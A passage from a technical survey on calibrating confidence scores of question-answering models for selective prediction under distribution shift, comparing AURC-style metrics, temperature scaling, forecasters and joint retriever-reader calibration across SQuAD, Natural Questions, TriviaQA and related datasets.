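The underconfidence on SQuAD arises because its training questions each have only one accepted answer, while its test questions can have several. A model trained to predict one annotator's answer may split its probability among several acceptable ones, and MaxProb then estimates only the chance of matching one of them.

Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by regrading the SQuAD answers against only one reference answer each. MaxProb was then well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the OOD questions. The calibrator became almost perfectly calibrated on both. They kept the usual grading for their main experiments because several spans are often equally correct.

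This result changes how to interpret the difference between the datasets at a MaxProb of 0.6. With a single reference answer, a well-calibrated model would be right on about 60% of SQuAD questions at that score. If OOD accuracy stayed at 45%, the difference would shrink from 35 points to 15, so more than half of it may come from the number of accepted answers. The SQuAD figure is still valid, because the additional answers are acceptable. But the calculation suggests that some OOD answers are marked too harshly, as the inspection of confident TriviaQA errors found, and that more generous marking on those datasets would reduce the apparent overconfidence. Some overconfidence would probably remain, though nobody has measured how much.

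### Varying the proportions

If the harm comes from comparing ID answers with OOD ones, it should be greatest when a test set contains many of both. If w is the OOD share, the probability that one of two randomly drawn questions is ID and the other OOD is 2w(1 − w). This is zero when w is 0 or 1, 37.5% when w is 0.25 or 0.75, and 50% when w is 0.5.

Kamath and colleagues varied w across its whole range and compared the AURC of their calibrator with that of MaxProb, averaging over the five OOD datasets. The two scores were nearly equal when all the questions came from SQuAD or all came from the other dataset. The calibrator's advantage was largest when the two were mixed, and was 2.1 points at w = 0.5 in the main experiment. One would expect this pattern if MaxProb's main weakness were in comparing questions across datasets.

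Both scores ranked the same reader's answers, so at each value of w they had the same error rate and the same floor. The difference between them can only come from how they ranked those answers.

Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator for each test mixture, matching the proportions in its training data to those in the test set and using a third dataset as the source of OOD examples. At w = 0, the calibrator was trained only on SQuAD questions, and at w = 1, only on questions from the third dataset. A developer who doesn't know the future share of unfamiliar questions can't do this. The experiment doesn't show how well a calibrator trained once, on fixed proportions, would perform as the test proportions changed.

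They also concluded that MaxProb performs well when all questions come from one source. The near-ties support only the weaker claim that the calibrator adds little there. The calibrator's inputs were mostly the reader's own probabilities, plus the passage and answer lengths, so both scores could rank OOD answers poorly for the same reason. Judging whether they did would require knowing how far each score was from the floor at w = 1.

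### Subtracting the floor

Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC, which is the AURC minus its floor, to compare confidence scores across problems of different difficulty. A sweep over w involves the same kind of comparison, because each mixture has its own error rate.

Subtracting the floor from AURC can change how a result is interpreted. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 examples from a third dataset to the reader's training data, MaxProb's average AURC on the equal mixtures fell from 20.54% to 19.61%. The floor also fell, from 9.64% to 8.83%, because the new readers were more accurate. The lower floor accounted for 0.81 points of the 0.93-point improvement, while the excess fell only from 10.90 to 10.78 points. The additional training made the readers better at answering questions but hardly any better at recognising their errors.

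Raw AURC can mislead even more when w varies. Suppose that a system with the accuracies in the SQuAD and TriviaQA table had an AURC of 15% at every w from 0 to 0.75. That AURC would be three-quarters of the way from the floor to the value for a random ranking at w = 0, but only an eighth of the way at w = 0.75. The ranking would have become much better while AURC stayed the same. AURC couldn't remain at 15% up to w = 1, where the floor is 16.5%. If the system were equally accurate on both datasets, the floor would be the same at every w, and a constant AURC would only require the ranking to stay as good as it was.

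Dhuliawala and colleagues reported raw AURC in their sweep, so the meaning of their steady curves depends on how accuracy changed as they added TriviaQA questions to the test set. Accuracy may not have fallen much, because their system retrieved its own passages and was trained on data from Natural Questions, and the similar pipeline that Si and colleagues tested was about equally accurate on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Comparisons between confidence scores at the same w are safer, as long as the scores rank the same answers.

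### Objections to excess AURC

Later research has questioned whether subtracting the floor removes the influence of accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which excess AURC still depended on accuracy. The same problem appears in the table of SQuAD and TriviaQA mixtures, where the excess for a random ranking (the "Difference" column) doubles from 17.1 to 35.1 points, even though the ranking is equally uninformative at every w. A rising excess therefore doesn't prove that the confidence scores have become worse at ranking.

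Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures and on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. They found that accuracy fell further below the perfect-ranking bound as the shift became more severe. This gap, integrated over all coverages, is the same as excess AURC. They took its growth as a sign that abstention no longer isolates the easy cases. But lower accuracy would widen the gap somewhat even if the models' ability to rank stayed the same, so the result is weaker evidence of poor ranking than it looks.

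One remedy is to divide the excess by its value for a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Cattelan and Silva proposed this normalised AURC, but Traub and colleagues object that, like the AURC, it gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

That weight can be calculated. An error at rank j raises the risk at every coverage from j to n, by 1/j at first and by 1/n at the end. *UtilityBench* (2026) accordingly writes the AURC as a sum over the errors, in which the error at rank j has the weight

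α_j = (1/n)(1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

For large n, this is close to −ln(u)/n, where u = j/n is the error's position in the ranking. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the corresponding logarithmic form. An error at the edge of the most confident 1% of answers counts 6.6 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

In the ten-answer example, the errors were at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, and the AURC was 18.9%. If the error at rank 4 moves to rank 1 and the other nine answers stay in the same order, the AURC rises to 37.2%, almost as high as the 40% expected of a random ranking.

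Traub and colleagues found a real case in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One of two systems was more accurate and better at ranking its errors, yet it had a worse AURC than the other. A handful of confident errors out of 446 caused this, and they were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The same problem probably affects question answering, where many confident "errors" are acceptable answers that the marking scheme rejects. If such rejections are more common on OOD datasets than on SQuAD, they will inflate the AURC more as w grows, and subtracting the floor won't correct for them.

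Traub and colleagues proposed replacing the AURC with the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It averages the wrong answers the system gives as a fraction of all questions, including those it declines to answer. In the ten-answer example, the AUGRC is 14% before the error moves to the top and 17% afterwards. When they used it instead of the AURC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of their six image datasets.

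AUGRC also has an exact relationship to accuracy a = 1 − e and to AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The last term is the floor for this measure. The other term combines the quality of the ranking with a(1 − a), which changes with w. For the SQuAD and TriviaQA mixtures, a(1 − a) grows from 0.154 at w = 0 to 0.250 at w = 1, so the excess would grow by 62% even if AUROC stayed the same. This effect of accuracy is explicit in the formula, and dividing by a(1 − a) removes it.

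Whether the AURC's weighting of confident errors is a fault depends on how the system is used. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Errors among the most confident answers matter a lot if a system answers only its most confident 5% of questions. Operators of most question-answering services probably want to answer far more than that, so the low-coverage end of the curve matters little to them.

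None of these measures accounts for how much damage a wrong answer does. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC and the same excess, even if one system's most harmful errors are at the top of the ranking. In a mixture, this would matter if mistakes on unfamiliar questions were more serious than those on familiar ones.

Researchers haven't settled on one measure. Among studies of language models, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports raw AURC, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports excess AURC, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUGRC. For a sweep over the OOD share w, excess AURC is clearly better than raw AURC because it removes the part of the increase that no confidence score could prevent. It should be reported with the error rate at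 each w, so that readers can calculate the floor and the value for a random ranking. An AUROC for each mixture would help show whether excess AURC rises because the ranking gets worse or only because accuracy falls.

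## How calibrators fitted on in-distribution data work

A calibrator turns the outputs of a question-answering system into a better confidence score. It leaves the system unchanged, so a developer can fit one with a few thousand labelled questions. These must be held out from training, because the system does unusually well on questions it trained on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that training can produce overconfidence because, once a network gets almost all its training examples right, raising its confidence further still lowers the training loss. But Kamath and colleagues' model, which made only two passes over SQuAD, was not overconfident on new SQuAD questions.

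Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution questions violate that assumption, and how this affects calibration depends on what information the calibrator uses.

### Rescaling with one or two numbers

A reader gives each candidate answer a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits for one question into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, first divides every logit by the same positive number T:

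p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T), summed over all candidates k

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence in the top answer, while a temperature below 1 raises that confidence. The order of the candidates for a given question stays the same, so the system's answers and accuracy don't change.

To fit T, one usually minimises the negative log-likelihood on the held-out questions:

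NLL(T) = −Σ ln p_correct(x_i; T), summed over the questions x_i

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a single number, T, chosen to minimise negative log-likelihood on in-distribution data. This loss penalises a low probability for the correct answer. It is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes temperature scaling as a single-domain method.

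In question answering, the list of candidates may contain several correct answers or none. Si and colleagues therefore chose the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out Natural Questions examples.

Platt scaling is an older method with two parameters. It takes a single score z for the chosen answer and returns

q = σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

*a* controls how steeply confidence rises with the score, and *b* shifts all the confidences up or down. Both are fitted on held-out answers marked correct or wrong. As long as *a* is positive, ranking answers by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by score.

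Guo and colleagues also describe two methods that don't assume a formula of this kind. Histogram binning groups held-out answers by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. With five bins fitted to the ten invented answers in the earlier table, the top four would all get a confidence of 0.75, so no threshold could separate the three correct answers from the wrong one. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give two answers the same confidence but can't reverse their order.

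### When a temperature changes the ranking

Abstention depends on the order of answers to different questions, and temperature scaling doesn't always preserve that order. It does when every question has two candidates. The confidence in the top answer is then

p = σ((z_1 − z_2) / T)

which is Platt scaling of the gap between the logits, with a = 1/T and b = 0. A question with a larger gap gets a higher confidence at every temperature. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) accordingly limits the claim that scaling preserves the ranking to questions with two options.

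Temperature scaling may help little with abstention. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a single temperature reduced the ECE of language models that moderate content by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reports a more extreme case, in which a model stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two candidates gave a fitted temperature of about 47.9, which squeezed all the confidences into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order.

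With more than two candidates, the order can change. For example, question A might have a top logit of 4 and twenty other candidates at 0, while question B has a top logit of 0.9 and one other candidate at 0.

| Question | Top logit | Rivals at 0 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

For a top answer that leads m equal rivals by a gap d, the log-odds of its probability are

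ln(p / (1 − p)) = d/T − ln m

Raising the temperature shrinks the gap term but not ln m, so confidence falls most on questions with many rival answers. In this example, the order of the questions by confidence reverses at a temperature of only 1.03.

Raising the temperature can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence, even when both have the same number of candidate answers. With three candidates each, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.58 and 0.64. The order reverses because the first answer has two plausible rivals and the second has only one, so this can also happen in retriever-reader systems that keep a fixed number of candidates.

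The new order is better if questions with many plausible rival answers are wrong more often than their original confidence implies. Rabanser and Papernot cite one study in which calibration made abstention worse and another in which temperature scaling improved it. In their own experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes choosing T to minimise the AURC on held-out data. This can't help if the confidence score is the top logit or the gap between the top two logits, because dividing every question's score by the same T preserves the order.

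Temperature scaling might even have worsened calibration on OOD questions for Kamath and colleagues' reader, though they did not test this. Under the usual grading, the reader was underconfident on SQuAD, so a temperature chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy there would be below 1. That would raise its confidence in OOD answers, which was already too high.

### A separate temperature for each question

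Temperature prediction replaces the single T with a value that depends on the question. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' version, a small neural network takes the logits Z_i for question i and produces the temperature τ_i:

1/τ_i = σ(network(Z_i))

A network predicts the temperature τ_i, and the softmax uses the logits Z_i divided by τ_i. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to increase the probability of the correct answers. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) also uses a network that predicts the temperature from the logits.

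A network that uses the logits to assign each question its own temperature can reorder questions by confidence, even if each has only two candidate answers. Suppose the gap between the two logits is 2 for one question and 1 for another, so the confidences are 0.88 and 0.73. If the network assigns temperatures of 4 and 1.25, the confidences become 0.62 and 0.69. The network can do this only if the logits contain some sign that the answer with the larger gap is less reliable.

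In the formula above, σ is always below 1, so τ_i is always above 1. The method can therefore only lower the reader model's confidence. This suits an overconfident system but can't correct the kind of underconfidence that Kamath and colleagues found on SQuAD.

### Forecasters

A forecaster is a separate classifier that predicts whether the system's answer is correct. To fit one, a developer runs the system on held-out questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier on these labels. Its predicted probability that an answer is right becomes the confidence score. The classifier can combine several inputs in any way the data supports, so it can change how answers rank by confidence.

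Dhuliawala and colleagues fed the raw logits of the system's top three predictions to gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of classifier with more inputs: the original confidence, how evenly the probability was spread over the candidates, the lengths of the input and the answer, and the perplexity of the input. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a high value may indicate that a question is unlike the model's training data.

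Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the reader's five highest probabilities. For the version fitted only on SQuAD, they trained the forest on 3,200 questions and used another 800 to choose its settings. Logistic regression and a small neural network did slightly worse.

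To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers removed them in turn from a forest fitted on SQuAD and a third dataset, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and out-of-distribution questions. All figures are percentages.

| Inputs | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.06 | 29.42 |
| Without the top probability | 18.61 | 55.46 | 29.27 |
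| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.29 | 26.67 |
| Without any probabilities | 26.41 | 24.57 | 0.08 |
| Without passage length | 19.79 | 51.73 | 24.24 |
| Without answer length | 18.60 | 55.67 | 29.30 |

Removing the top probability made little difference, probably because the next four probabilities largely determine it. Removing passage length raised the AURC by 1.32 points, almost two-thirds of the forest's 2.07-point advantage over MaxProb.

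Passage length may have helped mostly by indicating which dataset a question came from. With only the two lengths as inputs, the AURC was 26.41%, close to the 25.5% expected of a perfect dataset detector. Kamath and colleagues say passage length is informative because longer passages contain more possible answers and because typical lengths differ greatly between datasets. A forest fitted on SQuAD alone can't learn from the differences between datasets.

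More flexible calibrators aren't always better calibrated. Si and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another type of classifier, on about a dozen kinds of input, and the ECE rose from 30.4% to 52.3% on Natural Questions and from 44.4% to 62.4% on HotpotQA. This was partly because they resampled the training data so that half the answers were correct, while the system was right only about 35% of the time. That could raise average confidence by at most about 15 points, so most of the error must have another cause. The classifier also changed some of the system's answers, and choosing the candidate with the highest predicted probability tends to select overestimates.

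### Calibrating the retriever and reader together

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the retriever and the reader of their pipeline separate temperatures, t_1 and t_2:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(documents | question; t_1) × P(answer | question, documents; t_2)

The simplest of the three fitting methods compared was to treat the retriever as perfect and fit only t_2. This works poorly when retrieval fails, because the reader was trained only on passages that contained the answer and is often confident about passages that don't.

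They also tried fitting t_1 and t_2 separately, which requires labels showing whether each retrieved document is relevant. Most datasets don't have these labels, so a document counts as relevant if it contains the answer string. For example, the answer to a question about who won the women's World Cup in 2017 is "England", so a document saying that a World Cup would take place in England counts as relevant. The fitted t_1 therefore matches the retriever's confidence to how often documents contain the answer string, which is more often than they are useful.

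Joint calibration fits both temperatures to the correctness of the final answer and needs no labels for the documents. It sums over every set of documents that the retriever might return. A collection of only 1,000 documents has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, so the computation has to use a sample of them. With ordinary sampling, a small change in t_1 either leaves the selected documents the same or suddenly replaces one, and gradient descent can't use such jumps to improve t_1.

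Dhuliawala and colleagues solved this with a method called Gumbel top-K sampling, which has the following steps:

1. Add random noise to each document's logit. The noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The document with the highest noisy logit is then an exact random draw from the retriever's softmax distribution.
2. Remove that document and take the next highest, until there are K documents.
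3. To make the procedure differentiable, replace each choice of the highest logit with a softmax over the noisy logits. Each round then gives every document a weight d_i between 0 and 1.
4. Instead of removing a document after each round, add ln(1 − d_i) to its logit. A document with a weight near 1 drops almost out of the next round, and one with a weight near 0 is hardly affected.
5. Add up the weights from the K rounds.

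For example, suppose three documents have noisy logits of 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, and K is 2. Exact sampling selects the second document, then the first. The softened version gives weights of 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04 in the first round and 0.46, 0.47 and 0.07 in the second, for totals of 0.85, 1.05 and 0.10. The totals change smoothly with the logits, so gradient descent can adjust t_1. The softmax in step 3 has its own temperature, which starts high and falls during training, so the weights move towards a clear choice of K documents.

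The table gives the resulting ECE in percent. The question-answering systems used Natural Questions for both fitting and testing. The third system checked claims against Wikipedia sentences.

| System | Components calibrated | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature prediction | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative QA | Reader only | 55.1 | 47.31 | 45.22 | 5.40 |
| | Each separately | | 33.47 | 35.31 | 11.35 |
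| | Jointly | | 3.75 | 3.56 | 4.21 |
| Extractive QA | Reader only | 37.1 | 8.56 | 8.11 | 4.68 |
| | Each separately | | 10.32 | 7.42 | 12.74 |
| | Jointly | | 2.94 | 2.38 | 2.96 |
| Claim verification | Reader only | 7.02 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| | Each separately | | 16.35 | 23.6 | 26.73 |
| | Jointly | | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

Joint calibration was best in every case, but its benefit varied. The benefit was very large for the two temperature methods on generative question answering, where rescaling the generator alone left the ECE at 47.31%. The forecaster gained little, because its ECE was already 5.40% with the reader's outputs alone. Its ECE was probably this low because its training labels record whether the final answer was right, so they already reflect the retriever's failures.

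Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence on all answers. For the question about *Corrie* episodes, where the retriever returned a passage on *Clarkson*, temperature scaling reduced the confidence from 0.49 to 0.22. The retriever's factor stayed at 0.99, so the whole reduction came from the reader's factor. Temperature prediction lowered the retriever's factor only to 0.90. On generative question answering, the forecaster reduced confidence by 46% on wrong answers and 38% on correct ones. This corrects overconfidence well but makes confidence only slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

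The simpler methods held up better when the extractive system used 50 documents instead of ten. The ECE stayed at about 3% for temperature scaling and fell from 2.88% to 2.32% for Platt scaling. It rose from 2.38% to 4.90% for temperature prediction and from 2.96% to 5.10% for the forecaster. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the number of inputs to the forecaster grows with the number of documents.

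### When a calibrator transfers to another dataset

Let s stand for everything the calibrator receives about an answer, such as its logits or the passage length. Fitting on ID data estimates the probability that an answer is correct given s, among ID questions. The result is valid for OOD questions if

P(correct | s, ID) = P(correct | s, OOD)

for every s that occurs among them. Accuracy can still be lower on the OOD dataset, as long as its questions more often have values of s that indicate a likely error.

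If π(s) is the share of OOD questions among test questions with inputs s, accuracy on the mixture is

P(correct | s) = (1 − π(s)) × P(correct | s, ID) + π(s) × P(correct | s, OOD)

When the two probabilities are equal, π(s) has no effect, and the same calibrator is correct for any share of OOD questions. Its AURC can still rise as that share grows, because more of the questions have a low chance of being answered correctly.

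MaxProb alone doesn't meet this condition, as the SQuAD reader's results at a MaxProb of 0.6 show. The correct confidence for those answers would be 80% if none of the questions were OOD, about 71% if a quarter were, and 45% if all were. A fixed function of MaxProb gives them the same confidence in all three cases, so it can't be correct in every one.

Adding inputs to the calibrator can make the two probabilities more or less similar. They differ widely when passage length is the only input. SQuAD and Natural Questions passages have similar average lengths by Fisch and colleagues' count, but the SQuAD reader was only about half as accurate on Natural Questions as on SQuAD. TriviaQA and SearchQA passages are also similar in length, but the reader was less than half as accurate on SearchQA as on TriviaQA.

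A calibrator fitted on SQuAD also has hardly any data on long passages, so its predictions for them depend on the type of model. A decision tree can only split at lengths within the range of its training data, so it treats an average TriviaQA passage, with 784 tokens, like the longest SQuAD passages. Logistic regression extends the trend from SQuAD to longer passages, with no evidence that it holds there. For example, if the log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.2 for every 100 tokens within SQuAD (an invented figure), an answer with a confidence of 80% at 137 tokens, the SQuAD average, would get 52% at 784 tokens.

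Other inputs can have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues tried adding question length and the question's word overlap with the passage, but neither improved results on their validation data. They suggest that a long SQuAD question may be easier because more of its words can match the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may contain a conjunction that a model trained on SQuAD handles poorly. Longer questions would then be more likely to be answered correctly on SQuAD but less likely on HotpotQA.

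A developer can't check the transfer condition with ID data alone, because one side of the equation requires marked answers to OOD questions.

### Temperature scaling on unfamiliar datasets

Si and colleagues tested how well a temperature fitted on Natural Questions worked for the same pipeline on three other datasets. The table gives the results, in percent, when the system compared spans across ten passages.

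| Test dataset | Exact match | ECE before | ECE after | MacroCE before | MacroCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 25.4 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9 | 41.0 | 12.5 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| SQuAD | 12.4 | 41.7 | 12.4 | 39.5 | 39.7 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE substantially on every dataset, but the remaining error was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large on the out-of-distribution datasets as on in-distribution data. Among the out-of-distribution datasets, it was smallest on TriviaQA, where the system was about as accurate as on Natural Questions.

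Si and colleagues argue that these reductions are misleading. After scaling, every confidence on HotpotQA lay between 0.1 and 0.5, so users get little help deciding which answers to trust. They also tried giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out Natural Questions examples. This gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on both Natural Questions (2.0% against 4.7%) and HotpotQA (11.3% against 13.7%), although identical confidences can't rank answers.

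The SQuAD result is more favourable to temperature scaling. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 32.9%, and assigning that confidence to every SQuAD answer would have given an ECE of 20.5%. The scaled confidence had an ECE of 12.4%, so it must have reflected some of the drop in accuracy.

MacroCE, the measure that Si and colleagues propose instead, is the average of two errors: how far confidence falls below 1 on correct answers, and how far it rises above 0 on wrong ones. Both count equally, however many answers of each type there are. It can be written as

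MacroCE = ½ × (1 − (average confidence when correct − average confidence when wrong))

On HotpotQA, scaling lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 44.8% for correct answers and from 67.0% to 36.1% for wrong ones. Both fell by about 30 points, and the gap between them grew only from 7.6 to 8.8 points.

MacroCE doesn't measure ranking directly either. If every correct answer had a confidence of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly, but the MacroCE would be 49%, almost as bad as the 50% that a constant confidence gives. A small change in MacroCE therefore doesn't show that the ranking stayed the same.

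Si and colleagues' own method, ConsCal, compares the final model's answer with the answers from five checkpoints saved during training, which provide information that the final logits don't contain. It sets the confidence to 1 if enough checkpoints agree with the final answer and to 0 otherwise. The required number is chosen on held-out data. When asked who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, the model correctly answered Urge Overkill early in training but later switched to Neil Diamond, who recorded the original. Temperature scaling reduced the confidence in the final answer from 0.93 to 0.58, while ConsCal set it to 0. ConsCal's MacroCE was 31.7% on Natural Questions and 39.0% on HotpotQA, the best of the methods tested. But it has only two confidence levels, so an operator has almost no choice of coverage.

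The researchers also showed 100 answers to 20 people and asked them which were correct. Their judgments had an F1 score of 0.48 with the raw confidences, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Temperature scaling therefore seemed to help people, even though it had barely changed the MacroCE. With only five people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

### Shifts in accuracy

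Si and colleagues also created an extreme shift by resampling the system's answers. A temperature of 0.47, fitted on data with 90% correct answers, gave an ECE of 80.5% on data with 10% correct answers, compared with 70.0% without calibration. A temperature of 10, fitted on data with 10% correct answers, gave an ECE of 63.9% on data with 90% correct answers, compared with 8.0% without calibration.

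This experiment violates the transfer condition because resampling from 90% to 10% accuracy divides the odds of a correct answer by 81 at every confidence level. An answer with a 90% chance of being right in one sample has a 10% chance in the other. Real changes of dataset are usually milder, so the experiment represents the worst case, not a typical one. Resampling largely preserves how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, because the distribution of confidence within each group stays the same.

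Jiang and colleagues found that a fitted temperature can also make confidence too low on new data. They fitted a temperature for UnifiedQA, a language model trained on many question-answering datasets, using seven multiple-choice datasets, and tested it on others. Some of the test datasets may have been new only to the calibrator, because UnifiedQA's training was so broad. When they combined temperature scaling with their other methods, the fitted temperature was 1.35, but the best value for the test datasets was 1.13. The model was slightly more accurate on the test datasets than on those used for fitting (74.8% against 72.2%), and the fitted temperature lowered its confidence too much.

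In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling alone reduced the average ECE on the main group of test datasets from 5.7% to 4.9%. On a much harder set of questions from many subjects, it reduced the ECE from 14.4% to 7.5%. Gradient-boosted trees helped less, reducing the ECE to 5.5% and 8.8%, respectively. These values aren't comparable with those of Si and colleagues because Jiang and colleagues included every candidate answer in the ECE, not only the top one.

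When fitted on SQuAD and NewsQA, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on extractive datasets only from 11.4% to 10.7%, and the trees reduced it to 10.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that candidate spans taken from a passage are harder to calibrate than prepared multiple-choice options. One reason may be that the spans often overlap. For a question about civil disobedience, the candidates included both "public official" and "public officials". Temperature scaling can narrow or widen the gap between the probabilities of such near-duplicates, but it can't add them together.

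## Tests of calibration on in-distribution data alone

The evidence for calibrating on ID data alone comes mainly from one experiment. Dhuliawala and colleagues used the generative reader FiD with a retriever and a training set from Natural Questions, and fitted their calibrators without any OOD questions. They then tested the system on sets with a growing percentage of TriviaQA questions. The uncalibrated system's AURC got significantly worse as that percentage rose, but the calibrated versions kept a steady AURC, and the forecaster did best.

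Other groups that fitted calibrators on in-distribution data alone found smaller gains. In the one detailed test that varied the share of out-of-distribution questions, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) more than tripled as that share grew.

### The Natural Questions and TriviaQA experiment

Dhuliawala and colleagues also reported the AURC of each method with no OOD questions in the test set. The values are in percent.

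| System | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Temperature prediction | Forecaster | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative QA | 53.57 | 44.85 | 43.21 | 39.10 | 22.25 |
| Extractive QA | 47.39 | 43.68 | 42.64 | 44.21 | 26.71 |
| Claim verification | 11.04 | 10.96 | 9.99 | 3.53 | 2.76 |

The best possible AURC depends only on accuracy, so accuracy can be calculated from it. For the generative system, the best possible AURC was 22.25%, which means it answered about 41% of the questions correctly. Ranking its answers at random would give an expected AURC of about 59%. Its uncalibrated AURC was 53.57%, only about five points better than chance.

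(The paper defines risk as the fraction of the whole test set that the system answers incorrectly, which would be a different measure with a different floor. But under that definition a system with a floor of 22.25% could never have an AURC above 44.4%, so the table must use ordinary selective risk.)

The normalised AURC is 0% for a perfect ranking and 100% for a random one. The forecaster lowered it from 86% to 46% for the generative system. Temperature prediction, the best method for the extractive system, lowered it from 56% to 43%. The generative system's score was therefore very poor without calibration, but about as good as the extractive system's with it.

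The uncalibrated score probably did so poorly because nearly all its values were close to 1. Its ECE on Natural Questions was 55.1%. If the system was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%, and the ranking of its answers depended on tiny differences near 1.

The meaning of a steady AURC depends on FiD's accuracy on TriviaQA, which Dhuliawala and colleagues don't give. The table shows what would follow, at three accuracies on the mixed test set, if the forecaster's AURC stayed at exactly 39.1% as they added TriviaQA questions. All figures are percentages.

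| Accuracy on the mixture | AURC floor | Expected AURC of a random ranking | Normalised AURC of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 28.3 | 65.0 | 30 |
| 41 | 22.3 | 58.8 | 46 |
| 47 | 17.5 | 53.0 | 61 |

If accuracy fell, the forecaster must have become much better at ranking answers from a dataset it had never seen, which is hard to believe. If accuracy rose, its ranking must have got worse, and the easier questions kept this from showing in the results. It seems most likely that TriviaQA was about as hard as Natural Questions, as it was for the similar pipeline that Si and colleagues tested, which lost no accuracy between the two datasets. In that case the forecaster's ranking did carry over to TriviaQA, but the experiment provides little evidence about datasets on which the system is much less accurate.

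The uncalibrated curve doesn't fit this reading perfectly. If accuracy had stayed at 41%, AURC could have risen by only about five points before the ranking was worse than random. A larger rise would mean that accuracy fell somewhat, or that the system was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The sweep's AURC values appear only in a plot, without a table or error bars, so it is hard to say which happened.

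The experiment also covers only one reader and one pair of datasets. It includes no calibrator fitted with OOD data, so it can't rule out that such data would have helped. Dhuliawala and colleagues do contrast their approach with that of Kamath and colleagues, which they describe as training a separate model to tell ID questions from OOD ones. That description fits Kamath and colleagues' dataset detector but not their main calibrator.

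A second test used unanswerable questions that Asai and Choi had analysed. Again, every calibration method improved the risk-coverage curve, and the forecaster did best. The test set presumably also contained answerable questions, because if every answer were wrong, no ranking could lower the risk. The paper doesn't state the proportion. For the query "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" (none did), the extractive system's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.53 with temperature scaling and to 0.31 with the forecaster. Such examples are weak evidence, since the calibrators also lowered confidence in correct answers.

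### A calibrator trained only on SQuAD

Kamath and colleagues had already tested a calibrator trained without OOD data, as a baseline for their own method. They trained the random forest only on held-out SQuAD questions and tested it on five mixtures, each half SQuAD and half one of the other datasets. They also tried test-time dropout. They ran each question through the reader 30 times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averaged the probabilities that the reader gave to its answer. The table gives the averages over the five mixtures, in percent.

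| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23 | 21.07 |
| SQuAD-only calibrator | 19.27 | 53.67 | 26.68 |
| Average over dropout runs | 18.35 | 57.49 | 29.55 |
| SQuAD-only calibrator with dropout inputs | 17.84 | 58.35 | 34.27 |
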